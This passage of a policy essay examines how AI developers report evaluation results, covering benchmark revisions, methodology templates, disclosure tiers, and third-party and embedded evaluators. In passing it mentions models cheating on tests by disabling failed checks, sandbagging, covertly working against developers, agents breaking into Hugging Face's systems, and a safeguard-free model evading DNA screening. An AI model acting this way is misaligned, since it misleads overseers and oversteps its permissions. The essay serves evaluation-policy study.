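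This is much better than the launch post, where OpenAI changed figures without logging the changes. OpenAI also repeated the HealthBench notice directly above the corrected table, where readers are most likely to see it.

The card gives only the new HealthBench values and does not describe the misconfiguration. Astra's score on HealthBench Professional, the part of the test for clinicians' work, is now 64.7, up from 63.4% in OpenAI's launch post. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is 60.5 in both documents. If the card originally had the same figure as the post, the correction raised Astra's lead over Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2. The new figure is probably right, but readers have to compare two documents and make that assumption to learn the size of the change. On launch day, according to Forlini, OpenAI also raised two of Anthropic's scores on the same test, from 56.6% to 58.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 and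 from 54.5% to 56.4% for Claude Opus 5. So three models' scores on one benchmark changed in under three weeks, and OpenAI posted a dated notice for only one of them.

| What a statistical revision policy asks for | What the Astra card provides |
|---|---|
| Dated versions | A date for each change, but only the current text |
| The old value beside the new one | New values only |
| The reason for the change | "A misconfiguration", with no details |
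| Notice of changes in method, in advance if they are major | Notices that accompany the results |

Changes in method make it especially hard to follow progress over time. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the Astra system card, quotes a notice that OpenAI had updated its scoring and test infrastructure for ExploitBench since the GPT-5.6 Sol card, and that this "slightly increases benchmark scores overall". Readers who compare the two cards can't tell how much of Astra's gain comes from the new scoring. A statistics office would normally calculate an overlapping figure both ways, which for AI would mean scoring one older model under both the old and new methods.

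OpenAI also warns that the scores it gives for earlier models may differ from those it published at launch, since it may have tested later versions of the models. It advises against comparing the card's figures with older cards because its graders, datasets and policies change. The warning is honest, but readers have to find out for themselves which scores have changed. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted a "honeypot", an off-limits target that was easier to attack. The rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot is 48.2% in the launch post and 55.4%, at maximum reasoning effort, in the card. The two figures may come from different settings, but the post does not give the setting it used.

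US employment statistics are an example of a fuller record. In its July 2025 jobs report, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of jobs added from 144,000 to 19,000 for May and from 147,000 to 14,000 for June. Horrigan explains that employers have three months to send in their data. About 60% respond in time for the first estimate, 90% to 92% by the second and 95% by the third. The bureau also updates its seasonal adjustments each month.

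The Trump administration fired the head of the bureau over these revisions and claimed that June's was the largest since 1968. Because the earlier revisions were on record, Horrigan could check the claim, and he found that June's was the 23rd largest since 1979 and the sixth largest since the survey adopted its current sampling approach in 2003. He also blames the bureau for failing to explain the change properly. The commissioner's statement, which the monthly report included until January 2023, could have done so.

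OpenAI's unmarked changes became a news story because the Internet Archive had kept the old pages. A developer might leave corrections unmarked to avoid giving critics something to attack, but the changes can still be discovered. Some outside testers already mark their mistakes. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, publishes errata.

A revised payroll figure is usually better than the first because it includes more employers, but a second run of a benchmark is no more accurate than the first. A developer who replaces the old score whenever the new one is higher is reporting the better of two runs, which adds 2 points on average in the 200-question example. Instead of copying the payroll policy, a sensible AI revision policy would treat changes according to their cause. If the developer finds an error, the corrected score should replace the old one, with the old one still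 visible. If the developer has only rerun the test, it should publish the average of the runs. A new grader or model version should start a new series.

### Irregular launches, leaks and early access

Statistical calendars work partly because every month ends on a known date, but model launches follow no regular schedule and are often delayed. The model and its settings keep changing until the last days before launch, as Chen told Forlini, so no developer could list three months ahead exactly what it will test.

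A release calendar can name an event instead of a date. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* committed its researchers to testing mid-tier conversational models from four companies, released after the registration and listed on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. It excluded "mini", "lite" and other special-purpose versions. Six models qualified, but the researchers counted only the first as a true test of their hypothesis and treated the others as exploratory. A developer could similarly promise to publish twelve named scores for the version customers receive, by the day they receive it. A deadline after the launch would be of little use for a safety test, since people would already be relying on the model.

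The list would also have to change as new tests replace old ones. ExploitGym, one of the hacking benchmarks in the Astra card, did not exist before 2026. OpenAI also explains in the card that it has stopped reporting two tests of prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model) because recent models score too well for the tests to be informative. Most launch posts don't disclose such changes. Under a calendar, OpenAI would have announced the decision before testing Astra, when it could not yet have known whether the new model would do badly on those tests.

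Companies may also worry that a calendar would help their rivals. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* discusses a similar worry that giving outside testers early access to models could leak release dates, information about capabilities and demonstrations of the model misbehaving. A calendar reveals much less than the model itself. A standing list of tests that applies to every model a company releases, with deadlines counted from the launch, contains nothing about what is coming or when. Rivals would learn which tests the company cares about, but they can already read that in its system cards.

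If a plan is too sensitive to publish, the developer can publish a hash of it or leave it with a third party, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows. But critics who can't read the plan can't object to a weak list of tests before the results come in, and afterwards the developer can answer that it followed its plan.

A harder objection is that the release date may matter less than who sees the results before it. OpenAI sent journalists a draft of the Astra post under embargo. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had gone through its usual testing process with the US government, which had not asked for changes, according to *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. Companies also talk to investors and large customers before a launch. An investor who learns a surprising score a week early can act on it even if the calendar is accurate. Such information will be worth more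 if OpenAI goes public, which Forlini reports could happen in 2027.

Neither a calendar nor the SDDS prevents this, but AI developers could easily adopt the SDDS rule that governments disclose early access. Each release could state which groups had the results beforehand, when they received them and whether anyone changed a figure afterwards. This disclosure would work better with a calendar, because people can only agree on what counts as early access if everyone else gets the figures at a fixed time. A developer could still leave an investor off the list, and outsiders would probably never find out unless the investor mentioned it.

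## The case for standard methodology summaries

A release calendar would show readers which scores to expect, but readers may still be unable to interpret those scores. Some researchers think missing information is the main fault in how developers report evaluations. They want developers to publish a methodology summary with every result so that readers can judge it for themselves. Each summary would follow a common template and briefly explain how the developer produced the result and how far readers can trust it.

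*STREAM (ChemBio)*, which covers tests of chemical and biological risk, argues that model reports often look like scientific papers but omit details that other scientists would need to scrutinise or repeat the work. It adds that some developers modify public benchmarks without clearly explaining how. For example, OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions of ProtocolQA, a public biology benchmark, into open-ended ones for its o3 model. OpenAI had a good reason, which was to make the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who missed the change would wrongly compare the new scores with scores from the original version. Medicine tackled a similar problem with CONSORT, a standard list of what a clinical trial report must contain.

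Developers can complete a standard summary with little effort because they already know how many questions they used and who wrote the answer key. The researchers who drafted STREAM wrote sample answers and found that many criteria took only a few sentences. But a template depends on honest answers. Argentina's price index had a published methodology and was still discredited.

### STREAM's criteria

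Three researchers each extended an earlier checklist, merged their drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | 3 | The ability and the threat it relates to, which scores would show that the model has or lacks that ability, and a sample question |
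| Test construction and scoring | 9 | Number and format of questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and limits on the run |
| Performance | 3 | Typical or best score, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baselines | 5 | How human experts did and under what conditions, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
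| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time staff had, and any disagreements |

A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and a full point for also giving all or most of the remaining detail. Few tests have to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only if people graded the answers and others only if a model did. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet 20. The information must be in the model report itself. If a benchmark's designers published human scores in their own paper, the developer gets credit only if its report repeats them.

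One of the most useful criteria in STREAM requires developers to state what scores would show. STREAM illustrates it with a hypothetical multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices score 60%. A model that scored below 60% would almost certainly lack expert-level skill, because answering such questions is easier than working in a laboratory. A higher score would be inconclusive, and the developer would need to test further. The developer must also state whether it set the threshold before or after the run.

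Another invented example shows why the elicitation criteria matter. The same model averages 47.3% in the standard set-up and 52.6% with a better scaffold. With that scaffold, more time and the best of five attempts, it reaches 63.7%. Human experts average 62% in the sample text on baselines, so the model would look well behind them if a report gave only the lowest score and about level with them if it gave only the highest. Taking the best of five inflates a score in an advertisement, but it can be reasonable in a test of weapons-related capabilities because an attacker can keep trying. Readers therefore need to know how a score was obtained.

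The interpretation criteria also cover more than method, such as how long staff had to consider the results before launch and whether anyone on the team disagreed with the conclusion. Official statistics have no real equivalent, because a statistics office doesn't decide what to do about the inflation it measures, whereas an AI developer runs the test, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model.

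STREAM considers a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion, and developers so far have met the criteria only in part. Even a perfect score would not show that the tests were good or the model safe, because STREAM grades only the reporting. A developer could describe a badly designed test in full and lose no points. STREAM accepts this on the grounds that an outside expert could then spot the flaw. Biosecurity specialists could do so, but most customers and journalists would not know what to look for.

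### The measurement institutes' document

Government testing bodies have also written guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the UK, the European Union and Japan, published a first list of agreed practices in February 2026 and *Best Practice* in July. *Best Practice* covers automated evaluations, in which a program or another model grades the answers, and is intended mainly for outside testers.

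It overlaps with STREAM on the basics, such as the number of questions, the sampling settings, the active safeguards, the uncertainty in the score and whether anyone checked a model grader against human graders. It also covers several points that are not among STREAM's criteria:

- using different questions to tune the prompts and to produce the final score
- which company hosted the model, because hosts may compress a model or limit how much text it can take in
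- whether the model cheated, for instance by finding answers online or disabling a check that it had failed
- whether the model mentioned that it might be in a test
- whether the model might have trained on the questions
- full logs of the run, with the version of the test and of the code

STREAM covers the interpretation of results in more detail. The network left interpretation out of its document, so a tester could follow the whole document without stating whether a score was worrying. It recommends human baselines where they would help, but lacks STREAM's detail on who took part, how long they had and what motivated them to do well.

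The rule on tuning is meant to prevent the same bias that comes from reporting the best of five variants. The network suggests dividing the questions into three sets. The tester uses two to five questions to try things out, 70% to 80% to tune the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only once, for the final score. According to the document, not keeping these sets separate is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

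Scoring a model on fewer questions makes the result less precise. A fifth of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions is about 40. For a model that would answer 60% of such questions correctly, the standard error is about 3.5 points on the full set and 7.7 on the smaller one, so a 10-point gap between two models scored on the smaller set could easily be chance. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

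Much of this advice concerns the records testers should keep, and the network asks them to publish only some of those records. The logs would be the best evidence, since an outsider could use them to find misgraded answers or cheating by the model. Readers of a published summary will see the logs only if the tester releases them.

### Evaluation Cards and Every Eval Ever

Reuel and colleagues point out that evaluators have not widely adopted documentation that requires filling in new forms by hand. Their Evaluation Cards (June 2026) instead gather what publishers have already disclosed and show readers what is missing.

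Many of the results come from Every Eval Ever, a shared file format and public database. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains how it works. Each result becomes a JSON record, a structured text format that programs can read. The record's four blocks cover who produced the result and how, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings they used, and what the score measures. Contributors can leave fields blank. Software automatically converts results from three widely used testing programs. When two results conflict, the database keeps both.

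The block on what a score measures is useful because the name of a metric or test can leave that unclear. The project found publishers reporting perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in three ways: per word, per byte and per token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, found conflicting scores for one LLaMA model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They needed a long investigation to establish that the testers had used different harnesses. A record that named the harness would have made this clear immediately.

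Evaluation Cards combine these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. The researchers derived their schema from recommendations in 52 papers on evaluation practice, then interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff about it. The schema covers five stages: design, preparation, running the test, maintenance, and publication. The working version has 28 fields and omits steps such as pilot runs, which are rarely reported in publications.

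Each score also gets an identifier with up to five levels. For example, someone who reads that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" can trace the number to the MATH family of benchmarks, the index of Artificial Analysis (a company that compares models), the MATH-500 version, its advanced-maths portion, and the metric, accuracy.

The cards then calculate four signals:

- Reproducibility: does the record include the minimum settings that someone would need to rerun the test? For a simple benchmark these are the temperature and the limit on reply length. For an agent they also include the harness, the plan for the run and its limits.
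- Completeness: how many of the 28 fields have an entry?
- Provenance: did the developer or an outsider report the score, and what known risks does the benchmark carry?
- Comparability: where there are several reports, do the scores differ by more than 5%, and which settings differ?

The cards give no grades or pass marks, unlike STREAM. A developer that discloses little simply has a card full of gaps.

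The study applied the cards to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (the total in the paper's abstract; the body gives 101,955). Almost all results lacked at least one basic setting, and no result on an agent benchmark came with a plan for the run or its limits. The median benchmark had a completeness score of 10.7%, or three of 28 fields. No record linked to a preregistered plan.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the low median partly reflects gaps in their sources. Likewise, a setting that a developer disclosed in a footnote counts as missing if nobody entered it in the database. The finding that developers supplied none of the basic settings therefore means that none were available in machine-readable form, not that developers kept them secret.

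The figures on who reports results should also be read with care. Results that only the developer had reported were much more common on agent benchmarks (15.1%) than on safety benchmarks (0.8%), but a public database is unlikely to include safety tests that exist only inside a company. The rate of divergence between reporters also depends on what is counted. Results diverged in about half of the groups in which several organisations reported the same metric, but in only 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party.

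### GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. It did so in the Provider Adapter, the set-up that keeps a model's hidden reasoning between requests (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). In the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

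A reader who wants to know how much the new model has improved on September's GPT-6 Astra could get four different answers, depending on which scores they find:

| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 62.7% | Standard, 70.3% | +7.6 points |
| Adapter, 99.9% | Adapter, 100% | +0.1 points |
| Standard, 62.7% | Adapter, 100% | +37.3 points |
| Adapter, 99.9% | Standard, 70.3% | −29.6 points |

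The last two rows are mistakes, although every score in them is correct. The top two rows compare like with like and still disagree, because the adapter scores cannot go any higher.

Both harnesses have legitimate uses. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends grading answers the same way every time but letting the method of obtaining them vary with the purpose of the test. A customer choosing between companies might prefer the standard harness, while someone building a product on OpenAI's own tools would learn more from the adapter. OpenAI has argued that benchmarks always measure the technical set-up as well as the model, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* agrees. The adapter also produced its higher score for less money. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 in the adapter and $26,098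 in the standard harness.

A short disclosure would prevent these mistakes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines both harnesses in one sentence. But the definition has to appear wherever the score does, and few readers noticed the footnote in OpenAI's launch post. If the harness is a field in a machine-readable record, any website that copies the score can also copy the harness and sort results by it.

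### What developers cannot publish

The main objection to a common template is that some details should stay private. Test questions about how to make a pathogen are themselves dangerous. Later models may train on published test questions, a problem known as contamination, and then score well without having the skill being tested. Descriptions of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help attackers, and developers regard some of their methods and private tests as trade secrets.

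The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, has proposed a way to sort this information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) cover biological tests and have three levels:

| Tier | Who sees it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general method, results on public benchmarks, limitations, and usually the models tested, sample tasks and main findings |
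| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Full threat scenarios, detailed methods and analysis, and details of elicitation |
| 3 | Those responsible for dealing with the risk | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets |

For eight of the 18 kinds of information on the list, the tier may depend on the result. A developer whose model has a dangerous ability may publish little more than an overall risk level, while one whose model does badly on the tests can publish a fuller report. This makes sense for security, but it leaves readers unsure whether a thin report means that the model has a dangerous ability or just that the company wrote a poor report.

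Some experts want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. These claims involve less sensitive information, and outsiders need the detail to review them. Weak elicitation also does the most harm in these cases, because it can miss an ability the model has.

The experts disagreed most openly about elicitation. Many wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but the forum found too little consensus to put these in the public tier. It suggests that developers could publish the hours they spent or their general approach. STREAM gives full credit only to developers that disclose much more, including resource limits, sampling settings and how staff designed the prompts. A developer that followed the forum's tiers could therefore lose credit under STREAM unless an independent body vouched for the unpublished details.

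Canada's AI Safety Institute wrote the AAIMES Network guide to what evaluators should share, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The institute wants evaluators to be as transparent as possible and to decide deliberately what to withhold. It also expects them to disclose conflicts of interest. The forum's tiers have the opposite default, since information should circulate more widely only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm.

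The institute describes three kinds of material to withhold, with something to publish in place of each:

- For datasets with dangerous content, evaluators should explain how they created and validated the data and perhaps provide synthetic examples. Vetted recipients with a legitimate need could see the real data.
- For ways around safeguards, they should publish a general description and send the details securely to the developer or to a government institute.
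- For questions that might leak into training data, they should publish some and keep a large proportion back, ideally with an impartial third party.

This list does not include trade secrets, although the Frontier Model Forum accepts commercial reasons for keeping some methods and data out of public reports. The difference matters because a developer could probably present almost any detail of its testing as proprietary.

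Secrecy also explains little of what is now missing from published results. Of the results that Reuel and colleagues examined, 95.6% omitted the limit on reply length and 93.9% omitted the temperature. Disclosing these basic settings would neither help anyone make a weapon nor reveal a test question.

### What readers can still check

When some questions are kept private, a much higher score on the public ones may mean that the model trained on them. This check needs a lot of questions, though. For a model that scores about 80%, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 11 points between two sets of 100 questions, or 3.5 points between two sets of 1,000. Readers would also have to trust that the two sets were equally difficult.

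Readers can check some results with only a few basic facts, such as the number of questions in a benchmark. OpenAI reported a GPQA Diamond score of 94.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark has 198 questions, so 187 correct answers would give 94.4% and 188 would give 94.9%. No single run on the full set could have produced 94.6%, so the figure is probably an average of several runs. A methodology summary would include the number of runs.

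Readers can do the same with a biological test whose questions are secret, provided the developer fills in the rest of the template. They can work out the margin of error from the number of questions, check whether the score exceeds the threshold by more than that margin, and check whether the developer's conclusion follows from its own rule. They can also judge whether the human experts had relevant qualifications and enough time.

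Readers of a methodology summary cannot judge the test itself. STREAM includes an invented example of a redacted question about modifying a pathogen. The redactions hide the pathogen, the gene and every step of the answer, but the accompanying text places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. A reader learns what kind of answer the test requires but has to trust the developer about the question's difficulty and the accuracy of the answer key. Readers also have to trust the quality of the elicitation if the developer publishes only the hours it spent, because the hours don't show how skilled the work was.

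STREAM lets developers omit sensitive details if they share those details with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. How much this helps depends on the statement. An institute might confirm only that it received the elicitation notes, or it might state that its staff read them and considered the elicitation effort adequate. In both cases the developer chose what to hand over, whereas an auditor could ask for other records.

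## The case for third-party evaluation

Supporters of third-party evaluation want outsiders to run the tests and report the results, because even a complete methodology summary comes from the developer. They argue that a company selling a model has reasons to choose flattering settings and to stop checking once it has a good score, even if all its staff are honest. Outsiders also bring knowledge and methods that the company lacks, so they may find things its staff miss.

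Developers still do most of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matched 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations behind them and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' system cards, and in some cases those developers funded them.

The companies partly accept this argument. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists three uses for outside assessments: confirming a company's safety claims, adding an independent method and supplying extra expertise. But it recommends them only "where appropriate", and the company decides when that is unless the law requires an assessment.

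### Outsiders running every launch score

Outside testers mostly look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, while developers run the ordinary benchmarks in their launch posts. Under one proposal, outsiders would run those too. This might help because developers run the same benchmark in different ways. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 tasks, Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks and later models on all 500. It averaged Claude Opus 4.5's score over five runs, Opus 4.6's over 25 and Opus 4.7's over five. OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks from its o3-mini model until it stopped using the benchmark. A model that solved 400 of those 477 would score 83.9%. On the full set it could score anywhere from 80.0% to 84.6%, depending on how it did on the 23 missing tasks.

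Under the proposal, a developer would give an outside organisation access to a near-final model at least a week before launch. The testers would evaluate every company's model in the same way and publish the results on launch day. If a company thought the standard set-up understated its model's performance, the testers could retest it with the company's own tools and publish both results, as ARC Prize already does.

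Third-party testing of a near-final model would make scores more comparable than any reporting template could. It would also stop developers from reporting the best of five runs, because the testers would control the number of runs. But developers would still choose the benchmarks, so they could leave out those they expected to do badly on. The testers would also need a way to check that the model they tested matched the one customers received.

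The proposal depends on companies joining voluntarily. Its supporters hope that once one developer signs up, others will look suspicious if they refuse. Something similar happened with Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for cars since 1997. Car makers first complained that its tests were impossibly severe, but they now take part because good ratings sell cars. Unlike a crash tester, who can buy a car, an AI evaluator needs the developer's permission to test a model before launch.

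### What AEF-1 requires

Outside testers and developers usually negotiate the terms of each test privately. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard for those terms titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. AEF-1 includes a checklist of questions for the evaluator to answer. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the forum.

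SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, groups its own commitments under five headings: access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, transparent methods and sensitive information.

AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", so the access needed depends on the test. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the standard recommends that evaluators see, where relevant, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), information about training, the developer's earlier results, and known vulnerabilities. SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the company will release. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to learn what the model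 could do if someone got past its safeguards.

The conflict-of-interest rules bar the developer from having "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose other potential conflicts, such as a competitor owning shares in it or staff who also work for the developer. SecureBio sometimes accepts money from companies to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results.

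The evaluator also controls the methods, the analysis and the public report. Under AEF-1, SecureBio commits to publishing which tests it ran, with which tools and settings, on which model versions, and how long it had access. The developer sees the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings. If SecureBio removes anything, it states whether the removal affects its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, opens with a similar statement that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, METR found no redacted information important to its conclusions.

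Much of AEF-1 relies on disclosure, as do the SDDS rules on integrity. An evaluator that gets too little time can still publish a result, as long as it tells readers how little time it had.

### SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio tested the biological capabilities of GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. NPR reported on SecureBio's AEF-1 disclosure. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. It then received "4 business days (6 calendar days)". According to the disclosure, an independent evaluation under AEF-1 often needs at least 20 business days.

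Short testing periods are common. SecureBio had access to an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April 2026. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

A short test makes some conclusions weaker than others. If SecureBio elicited a dangerous ability in four days, the model had that ability. If it found nothing, the model might still have had it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden ability, and that a team has a 10% chance of finding it on each day of testing if it exists. Both percentages are invented, but they show how the length of the test matters:

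| Business days of testing | Chance of finding the ability if it exists | Chance it exists if the team finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 40% |
| 5 | 41% | 37% |
| 20 | 88% | 11% |

On these assumptions, a clean result after four days should barely reassure anyone. Losing the fifth day matters little, because even the agreed five days were only a quarter of the time AEF-1 describes as often necessary.

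The example probably overstates how much a lack of time affects standard benchmarks, which SecureBio can run quickly because it already has them. SecureBio ran four tests of biological knowledge and three of multi-step work on the previous model, and its scientists also questioned the model directly, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Lack of time does more harm to that open-ended questioning and to the design of new tests. Readers of the Astra disclosure can reasonably trust SecureBio's scores more than any suggestion that it found everything worth finding. Without the disclosure, they might know only that a specialist group had tested the model.

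The Sol report also shows why access to a model without safeguards is useful. SecureBio gave the model a task that involved evading DNA suppliers' screening for dangerous orders. The launch candidate refused, while a version without its learned refusals succeeded on most attempts, though by a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. Someone who tested only the launch candidate could not have told whether the model was able to do the task.

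SecureBio had access to several versions of Sol and reported on one that was "stated to be the representative launch candidate". So even when an outsider runs the tests, readers have to take the developer's word that the tested model is the released one.

SecureBio has added its own rules to protect its tests from developers. It keeps some tasks private and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the tasks it shares, to catch models that were trained on the shared ones. It also marks tasks with "canary strings", unusual pieces of text that make leaked tasks easier to find online. Companies may not train on any of its tests, and SecureBio gives them summary scores so they can't work out which tasks to improve on. Its errata cover changes of mind as well as mistakes, and it has promised a time-stamped log of changes to its rules.

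### Three levels of access

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but is vague about what evaluators should see. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels in January 2026 to make this more concrete:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
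| Model | Answers and raw reasoning, with and without safeguards | Also token probabilities, control of sampling and training on the evaluator's own data | Also full access to the model's internal workings |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, assertions about internal tests, details of safeguards | Also tool and sampling settings and detailed methods of internal tests | Also full internal reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data |
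| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes, or when the release depends on the result |

Each level of access includes the ones below it. The extra access can make tests more accurate as well as broader. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a question once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who can only read answers and tries 500 times has a 61% chance of never seeing it. If the answer is short, a tester who can see the probability of each possible next word can calculate the rate directly.

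Access to a model's internal workings might also expose sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Researchers have had some success with methods that use this access on openly available models, but Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying them on a closed model.

Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the code calls "best practice", but some of their own examples fall well short of it. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio's test of Astra would also be too short to meet AL1, regardless of what else SecureBio could access.

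Developers object to deeper access mainly because evaluators could leak trade secrets or ways around safeguards, and because supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can handle both problems with measures that other industries use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and a single staff contact for evaluators. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for the leading companies today.

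Evaluators given a longer test may spend their time on a version that nobody will use, because a model can change a lot in the 20 business days before its release. They could do most of their work on an early version and repeat a small part of it on the final one, but the developer would then have to leave the final version unchanged for a few days.

The European Commission may get far more access for its own evaluations. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, described draft access rules that would cover model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the systems that host the model and every level of access the company's employees have.

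### Evaluators inside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first had two days on site and eventually six. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they judged significantly less reliable than human researchers.

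AI companies then began to promise embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company for longer and with access similar to its staff's. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged "employee-like access". In mid-September, Anthropic announced the first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture. NPR pointed out that Accenture already had a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

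On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report their disagreements.
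3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence, subject only to limited redactions within a fixed time.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that will survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

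The Accenture partnership seems to break the first condition, unless the firm's other business with Anthropic is too small to count as significant.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations. It presented the assessments partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord that the companies had signed that autumn, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms:

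| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, is under discussion |
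| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models; a longer study planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor training and fix faults | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Some of these terms come close to the letter's conditions. OpenAI chose several organisations with different skills. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings, and Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo's four months are about 20 times the time SecureBio had with Astra.

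Access is a weaker point. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, and Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages might show what employees worry about when no assessor is present. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment was narrower than METR had proposed.

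Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's former technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, whom the company had recently fired, accused it of quietly walking back Altman's promise. OpenAI responded that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme as a voluntary step but agreed that it fell short of the pledge. He noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

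### Who counts as independent

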